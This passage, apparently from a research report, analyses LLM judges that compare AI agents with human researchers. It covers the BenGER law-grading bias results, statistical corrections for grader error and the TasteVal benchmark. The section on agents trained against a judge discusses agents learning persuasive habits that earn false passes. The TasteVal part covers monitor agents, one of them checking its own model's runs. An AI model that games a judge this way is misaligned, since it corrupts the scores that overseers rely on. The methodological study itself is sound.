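*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because its human graders agreed much more. For each of 15 exam-style cases in German law, the researchers selected three solutions: one written by a person unaided, one by a person with AI help, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution out of 100 without knowing its origin. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.035 for the physics markers on the same kind of scale. Averaging three reviewers' grades raised it to 0.84.

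Six model judges then graded the same solutions with the same rubric, also without being told who wrote them. The table shows how far each judge's scores were above or below the reviewers' average. The first group includes both the unaided and the AI-assisted solutions.

In the last column, a positive number means that the judge was more generous to the models' solutions:

| Judge | Solutions by people (30) | Solutions by models (15) | Difference |
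|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 | +6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 | +8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 | +11.4 |

Five of the six judges were relatively generous to model-written work, the opposite of the physics result. Only Gemini's difference, at about three times its standard error, is clearly too large to be chance, and the others are within two standard errors of zero. The five results aren't independent, because every judge graded the same 15 model solutions. If the reviewers were harsh on those, all six judges would look generous. The pattern could also come from leniency towards weak work, if the model solutions were worse on average.

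On the other hand, the table may understate the difference between model-written and unaided human work, because half of the solutions in the human group involved AI help. If judges were as generous to those solutions as to the models' own, that difference would be twice what the table shows.

The choice of judge can decide whether people and models appear equal. Nagl and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score a larger set of solutions, and reported averages of 65.7 for people with AI help and 65.8 for the four strongest commercial models. With Gemini as the judge, those four models averaged 81.0. Going by the table, Gemini would have raised the human scores by only about seven points, to around 72.5, giving the models a lead of eight or nine points for the same work. This estimate is rough because the seven points come from only 30 solutions.

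The ranking of the models hardly depended on the judge. GPT-5.4-mini's ranking of 12 systems had a rank correlation of between 0.92 and 0.97 with each other judge's ranking. A stable ranking of agents doesn't guarantee a stable gap between agents and people, because extra leniency towards all model-written work can raise every agent's score without changing their order.

GPT-5.4-mini's average error was close to zero for both groups, but it seemed less accurate on individual model solutions. Its scores differed from the reviewers' average by 13.1 points on model solutions and 10.8 on human ones, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.76 respectively. With only 15 model solutions, these differences could be due to chance. Even if they are real, larger errors don't bias the average gap as long as they are too high about as often as they are too low.

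Nagl and colleagues also tested whether each judge could replace a human reviewer, by checking whether it was about as close to the other reviewers as that reviewer was. GPT-5.4-mini passed for three of the five reviewers on human work and for none on model work. The test on model work was harder to pass because it had half as many solutions. Nagl and colleagues take the lower agreement on model-written work as evidence against favouritism, but that doesn't follow, because correlation doesn't measure leniency.

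Neither study involves machine-learning research, and the closest studies that do don't give separate error rates for agents and humans. JudgeEval pools its results across all submissions, and Replica's human studies contain only agents' replications. Li and colleagues compared generated papers with human ones, but they asked which paper people preferred rather than checking individual requirements. The error rates for agent and human replications of machine-learning papers therefore remain assumptions. The physics and law results suggest that these rates can differ in either direction, so it would be unwise to assume that a judge favours agents or treats both groups alike.

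### Agents trained against the judge

The case that grading errors differ between agent and human submissions is stronger when developers have trained the agent with a judge's scores. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday this way, which made it more likely to repeat the behaviour in its higher-scoring attempts.

An attempt can get a higher score because it is better or because the judge overrated it, and training rewards both. Random errors mostly cancel out over many attempts, but consistent ones don't. If the judge regularly overrates attempts that confidently explain why a smaller experiment is adequate, the agent will learn to write such explanations. Liu and colleagues' agent learned to write longer, more elaborate research ideas in much the same way.

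In the error model, this kind of training raises the agents' false-pass rate and leaves the researchers' unchanged. Suppose an agent actually meets 50% of the requirements both before and after training, but its false-pass rate rises from 10% to 22%. Its score rises by six points, so it appears to catch up with researchers who had been six points ahead.

Faraday's training may make this problem worse in one respect. Besides scoring each attempt, the judge estimated how much each step had contributed, and training gave more weight to the steps it credited. This helps the agent learn which decisions were useful, but if the judge overvalues a persuasive passage, it may both raise the attempt's score and credit that passage.

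Falck and colleagues took precautions such as hiding the rubrics and letting the judge run the code. They also argue that judging a whole attempt afterwards gives an agent less to exploit than a fixed automatic score does, because the judge's assessment is a "moving target". This is only partly convincing, because the judge can respond to each new attempt but its underlying model and five broad questions stay the same, so an agent could keep exploiting any lasting weakness. They say it is not yet known whether this kind of training reduces cheating at scale.

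One of their experiments provides some evidence that the judge isn't easy to exploit. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, using the records of earlier attempts and the judge's feedback. The final instructions did not meaningfully raise the judge's scores. If a simple instruction could reliably fool the judge, this process would have had a good chance of finding it. Training can teach habits that are hard to put into an instruction, so the experiment doesn't rule out a subtler exploit.

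Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. Its success in new fields suggests that it didn't just memorise solutions, but doesn't rule out that it learned habits that earn false passes. The same judge graded both sets of tasks, using rubrics from the same model, so a habit that earns false passes in one field could earn them in another.

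Human preferences are better evidence, because Faraday's training never used them. Experts usually preferred Faraday's attempt when the judge had given it a large lead, so at least some of its advantage in those cases is real. This doesn't show whether Faraday's false-pass rate also rose, since an agent can improve its work while also learning to get passes it doesn't deserve. To find out, we would need experts to grade each requirement in attempts from before and after training.

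## Checking and correcting a grader used on both groups

Experts can check whether a grader treats agents and researchers alike by regrading some of each group's work. They can then use the results to correct the grader's scores. Regrading takes a lot of expert time, though, and a human baseline may contain too few submissions to reveal a modest difference in error rates.

### Auditing each group separately

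An audit starts with separate random samples of the judge's grades for agents' and researchers' submissions. A single pooled sample would be mostly agents' work, because agents produce far more of it. The auditors should choose the sampling plan in advance. If they look mainly at grades that seem suspicious, they will overestimate how often the judge is wrong. They can still sample some kinds of requirement more heavily, such as code requirements, as long as they weight the results to compensate.

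Two experts then grade each sampled requirement independently, and a third settles any disagreements. The experts shouldn't see the judge's verdict, which could sway them, or know whether an agent or a person wrote the submission. For code, hiding the author means removing work logs, revision histories and any comments that name a tool. The auditors can check how well this worked by asking the experts afterwards to guess who wrote each submission. In IdeaTaste, the reviewers could usually tell whether it was an agent or a person. The auditors should also report the experts' agreement for each group, because careless expert grading of one group would look like judge errors in that group.

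Here is an invented example in which the judge gives both groups a score of 50% and the experts check 500 requirements from each:

| | Agents | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on all requirements | 50% | 50% |
| Met, according to the experts | 200 | 250 |
| Unmet, according to the experts | 300 | 250 |
| Met requirements that the judge failed | 20 | 25 |
| Unmet requirements that the judge passed | 66 | 30 |
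| **False-fail rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **False-pass rate** | **22%** | **12%** |

The judge passes met requirements at the same rate for both groups, but it passes unmet requirements more often for agents, so the tie between the two groups' scores is suspect.

### Two ways to correct the scores

The Rogan-Gladen estimator, already applied to PaperBench, uses the error rates directly to correct the score. The corrected score is $(S - a)/(1 - a - b)$, where $S$ is the judge's score, $a$ the false-pass rate and $b$ the false-fail rate. This gives (0.50 − 0.22)/0.68, or 41.2%, for agents and (0.50 − 0.12)/0.78, or 48.7%, for researchers.

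The alternative is prediction-powered inference, which combines many judge grades with a few expert ones. It takes the judge's score on all the work and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overscored the sample that the experts checked:

$$\hat{p} = S - (S_{\text{sample}} - E_{\text{sample}})$$

The judge passed 246 of the agents' 500 sampled requirements (49.2%), while the experts passed 200 (40%). Subtracting this 9.2-point difference from the agents' overall score gives a corrected score of 40.8%. For researchers, the judge passed 51% of the sample and the experts passed 50%, so their corrected score is 49.0%.

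The table compares the methods. The intervals assume that the judge's errors are independent and that the judge graded so many requirements that only the experts' sample adds noticeable uncertainty.

| Method | Agents | Researchers | Researchers' lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Experts' sample alone | 40% | 50% | 10.0 points (3.9 to 16.1) |
| Correction for error rates | 41.2% | 48.7% | 7.5 points (1.6 to 13.5) |
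| Prediction-powered inference | 40.8% | 49.0% | 8.2 points (3.6 to 12.8) |

Both corrections turn the tie into a clear lead for the researchers, but only because they use separate error rates for each group. If the auditors had pooled the two samples, they would have used a false-pass rate of 17.5% for everyone, and both corrected scores would have been 44.9%.

Using shared error rates can also make a comparison less accurate than leaving the grades uncorrected. In biology, one of the subjects Fiedler studied, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. One judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of this bias, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at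 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting $1 - a - b$ for each group and the difference between the groups. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same error rates for both groups, but a small one doesn't make that safe. In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied and the judge seemed about equally reliable on both, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### When each correction works

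The correction for error rates requires the judge to make errors at the same rates in the audited sample as in the rest of the group's work, but the share of met requirements can differ between the two. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a simulation in which half of the scored responses were correct, while the share of correct responses in the expert-labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. The correction stayed unbiased throughout, but prediction-powered inference did not.

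A poor judge makes the correction for error rates very imprecise, because any error in the numerator is divided by $1 - a - b$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when it becomes better to ignore the judge and use the experts' grades alone. Under their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on met and unmet requirements must be right more than about 85% of the time to be worth correcting in this way, even when half of the requirements are met. SimpleJudge, at 83%, falls just short. None of the seven judges the paper tested on human votes between chatbot answers was good enough either, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini qualified on an easier benchmark.

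Prediction-powered inference remains unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, provided that the experts grade a random sample of the same group's work. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method require researchers to choose what the experts grade without regard to the preferences already collected. The method also works for paper ratings and partial credit, because it needs only the average difference between the judge and the experts. When requirements are graded pass or fail, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it is more precise in large samples than the correction for error rates.

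A refined version, called PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

$$\hat{p} = E_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(S - S_{\text{sample}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, while $\lambda = 0$ uses only the experts' sample. The method uses a smaller $\lambda$ when the judge is less informative, so a bad judge reduces precision only slightly.

Neither method helps much when the judge is inaccurate. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents to answer questions, added GPT-4o-mini's grades to 200 human-labelled examples. The judge had a high false-pass rate, and the paper concludes that large numbers of its grades couldn't replace even a modest number of human ones. Even with better judges, the gains can be small. On one set of tasks in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), earlier versions of the method produced intervals 93% as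 wide as those from human labels alone, and the paper's own version reduced this to 85%. In the invented example above, the figure was 75%. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that dividing the work into more uniform groups can make the intervals considerably narrower. For a replication, the three types of requirement would be natural groups.

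These conditions also limit the use of older test sets. JudgeEval is not a random sample of the submissions in PaperBench's human comparison, so using it for prediction-powered inference would be invalid. The grader's error rates on JudgeEval probably differ from its error rates on those submissions, so the other correction is unreliable too.

### How many requirements the audit needs

Suppose that the judge's true false-pass rate is 17% for one group and 22% for the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the auditors need this many unmet requirements from each group:

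$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.17 \times 0.83 + 0.22 \times 0.78)}{(0.22 - 0.17)^2} \approx 980$$

The auditors don't know in advance which requirements are unmet, so they have to grade some met ones too in order to find enough unmet ones. If agents meet 40% of requirements and researchers meet 50%, the auditors must check about 1,630 requirements from agents and 1,960 from researchers. If two experts each grade all of these and spend 15 minutes on each one, the limit PaperBench set for grading a leaf, they need about 1,800 hours in total. At \$100 an hour, that costs about \$180,000.

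The calculation also treats errors as independent, but errors within a submission tend to be correlated. If the auditors check $k$ unmet requirements per submission and the correlation between errors in the same submission is $\rho$, they need to check $1 + (k-1)\rho$ times as many requirements in total. With 50 unmet requirements per submission and a correlation of 0.05, the number rises from 980 to about 3,400 per group, drawn from 68 submissions.

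Checking more requirements in the same submissions adds less and less information. At a correlation of 0.05, one submission can't provide more information than 20 independent requirements would. The auditors would therefore need at least 49 submissions from each group, however thoroughly the experts graded them. PaperBench collected 12 human attempts and used three in its main comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of \$9,123 on each expert run in TasteVal. At that price, 49 human attempts would cost nearly \$450,000.

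Agents' submissions are much cheaper than humans'. If the auditors had an unlimited supply of them, they could measure the agents' error rate almost exactly and would need only about half as many human submissions. That is roughly 25, which is still more than most human baselines contain.

A small audit can still test for larger differences. If grading error explained the humans' entire lead over o1 in PaperBench, the judge might have wrongly passed 31% of the humans' unmet requirements and 12.5% of o1's. Detecting a difference that big takes only about 75 independent unmet requirements per group, or at least four submissions at the same correlation. PaperBench's 12 human attempts might therefore be enough to rule out grading error as the cause of the entire lead, but not to measure the lead precisely.

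When the human baseline is small, experts should probably grade all of it. At PaperBench's assumed cost of \$1,200 per submission, two experts could each grade the same 12 human attempts for a total of \$28,800. They would also grade a random sample of the agents' requirements, mixed in with the human ones, and prediction-powered inference would extend their grades to the rest of the agents' work. This puts both groups on the experts' scale without establishing whether the judge's error rates differ between them. It doesn't correct for a small sample of researchers, who may be unusually good or bad at the task.

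### Hiding the author and the style

Researchers often try to make a judge fairer instead of measuring its errors. Removing names and affiliations stops the judge from rewarding prestige, a bias found in all nine models in *Justice in Judgment*. This takes little effort and has no obvious downside. But the wording, formatting and choice of methods remain, so a judge biased towards model-written text can still favour agents.

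Rewriting every submission in one style, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas, addresses differences in wording and formatting but not in the choice of methods, and it won't expose invented results. It is also harder to do with replications than with ideas. A model could standardise the documentation, but rewriting the code might fix or introduce bugs, and then the judge would no longer be grading what the agent or researcher submitted.

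Statistically adjusting for style can make a grader less accurate when style is related to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried removing the effect of length from a judge's rankings. On one set of summaries, people considered the longer ones better, and the adjustment made the judge worse at finding the best summaries, lowering its score from 0.52 to 0.43. If researchers' reports are longer because they contain more experiments, correcting for length would penalise the researchers for doing more work.

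Telling the judge to ignore presentation can instead make it miss real differences in quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) used increasingly strict instructions to stop judges from preferring answers just because they had citations. Some judges then called many more pairs ties. Under the strictest instructions, the rate of recognising the better answer when it had no citations fell by 89 percentage points for Claude and 98 points for GPT-5.5. A judge like that could easily make agents appear to have caught up with researchers when they had not.

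### Swapping the order and adding judges

Some judges prefer whichever submission they read first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found this bias in most of the models it tested, and gives an example in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when two answers changed places. If the agent's work always came first, the bias would favour the agent. Judging each pair in both orders cancels it out. Assigning the order at random, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues did for the experts in Ideation Arena, balances it over many pairs. Neither method corrects a preference for one group's style, because that preference stays the same in both positions. Order doesn't matter when the judge grades one submission at a time against a rubric.

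Using judges from several model families reduces the effect of any one judge's bias toward related models, but it can't remove a weakness the judges share. If every judge wrongly passes the same 10% of agents' unmet requirements, a majority vote will pass them too. In BenGER, five of the six judges scored model-written solutions more generously than human ones, relative to the experts, so a vote among them might well have done the same.

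Asking one judge many times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated votes added little when the errors were correlated. Stronger judges were less biased towards length and position, but still had some bias. Upgrading also didn't reliably improve the grades. Among the Qwen3 judges, only the step from the smallest model to the next size up gave a robust gain, and successive releases of MiniMax's models gave none. An audit therefore applies only to the version of the judge that researchers tested. They can reuse the experts' labels by running a new judge on the same requirements and recalculating its error rates.

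Reporting results under more than one judge shows readers whether the conclusion depends on the judge, though it doesn't remove any error. In the main results for IdeaScientist, Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B both to run their agent and to score the proposals. Their comparison with other agents running on Qwen3.6-27B is fairly safe from self-preference, because the same model wrote both sets of proposals. Their leads of 5.9% over an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.1% over one running GPT-5.4 are more vulnerable to it. The judge showed little self-preference in their checks, but scores from a second judge in the same table would show whether these small leads hold under a different judge. Agreement between the judges still wouldn't prove that the leads are real, because the judges could share a bias.

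### Scoring results without a judge

For some research tasks, a program can calculate the main score, so no judge has to decide whose work is better. RE-Bench used this kind of scoring in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts on AI research and development. Each agent or expert did the whole task, so the scores combined skill at choosing experiments with skill at coding them.

In TasteVal, published in October 2026, the person or model being tested describes experiments in words, and a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 carries them out on a single GPU and reports the results. Nobody tells the coding agent whether a person or a model is directing it. The 24 experts and 20 models had the same limits of 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours overall. They could see their solutions' scores on validation data, but a script calculated the final score on hidden test data.

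The main measure is how much computing each participant needed to reach a given score. If the best expert attempt took 20 GPU hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its final scores were only 14% higher than the experts', measured from a weak starting solution. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals include 1, so they may have been no more efficient than the experts.

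The result for Opus 5.5 is good evidence that a model can, on average, outperform strong researchers at designing experiments for these tasks, since the baseline is the best of at least two expert attempts on each. The multiplier is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 won on every one. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for the experts too barely changed its multiplier. The size of the model's lead is less certain than the interval suggests, because Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation accounts for the choice of tasks and variation between model runs but treats the best expert attempts as fixed. Other experts might have set a higher or lower baseline. The multiplier is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the earlier Opus 5.0, then converted the result into human terms using models they could compare with both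 Opus 5.0 and the experts.

Models still have some influence on the scores. Opus 4.8 reviewed every proposed experiment and rejected those that were too vague or told the coding agent how to write the code. It rejected about 12% of the experiments in the best expert attempts, compared with 2% of Opus 5.5's. Most of the rejected human proposals were too vague, and rejections became less frequent as the experts got used to the system. A rejection used no GPU time, so it didn't directly reduce an expert's measured efficiency, but it took up the expert's time.

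The rejections may well have been fair. In a preliminary test, the monitor's decisions matched the researchers' own on all 30 experiments, but a monitor with an error rate of around 10% could still get that result. The test also doesn't show whether the monitor was equally accurate on people's and models' proposals. Auditing its decisions separately for each group would show that.

Another agent, running Opus 5.5, checked the finished runs for rule-breaking, such as training on the validation data. Jaffe and Sherburn manually confirmed every violation it reported, which protects participants from false accusations but doesn't reveal violations the agent missed. The agent flagged none of Opus 5.5's official submissions. Since Opus 5.5 was checking its own runs, a human review of a random sample of unflagged runs, from both models and experts, would be useful.

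This kind of scoring works only when researchers can define success in advance and measure it quickly. TasteVal doesn't test whether someone can choose a problem worth solving, and its tasks usually take less than ten minutes to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had access to the scoring method when they worked, so we can't tell which group would do better without it.

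A test score also can't measure originality, so Jaffe and Sherburn had to go back to a model judge to study it. The judge, Claude Fable 5.0, searched the literature and classified 540 of the models' submissions. It found none with a major component that was entirely new.
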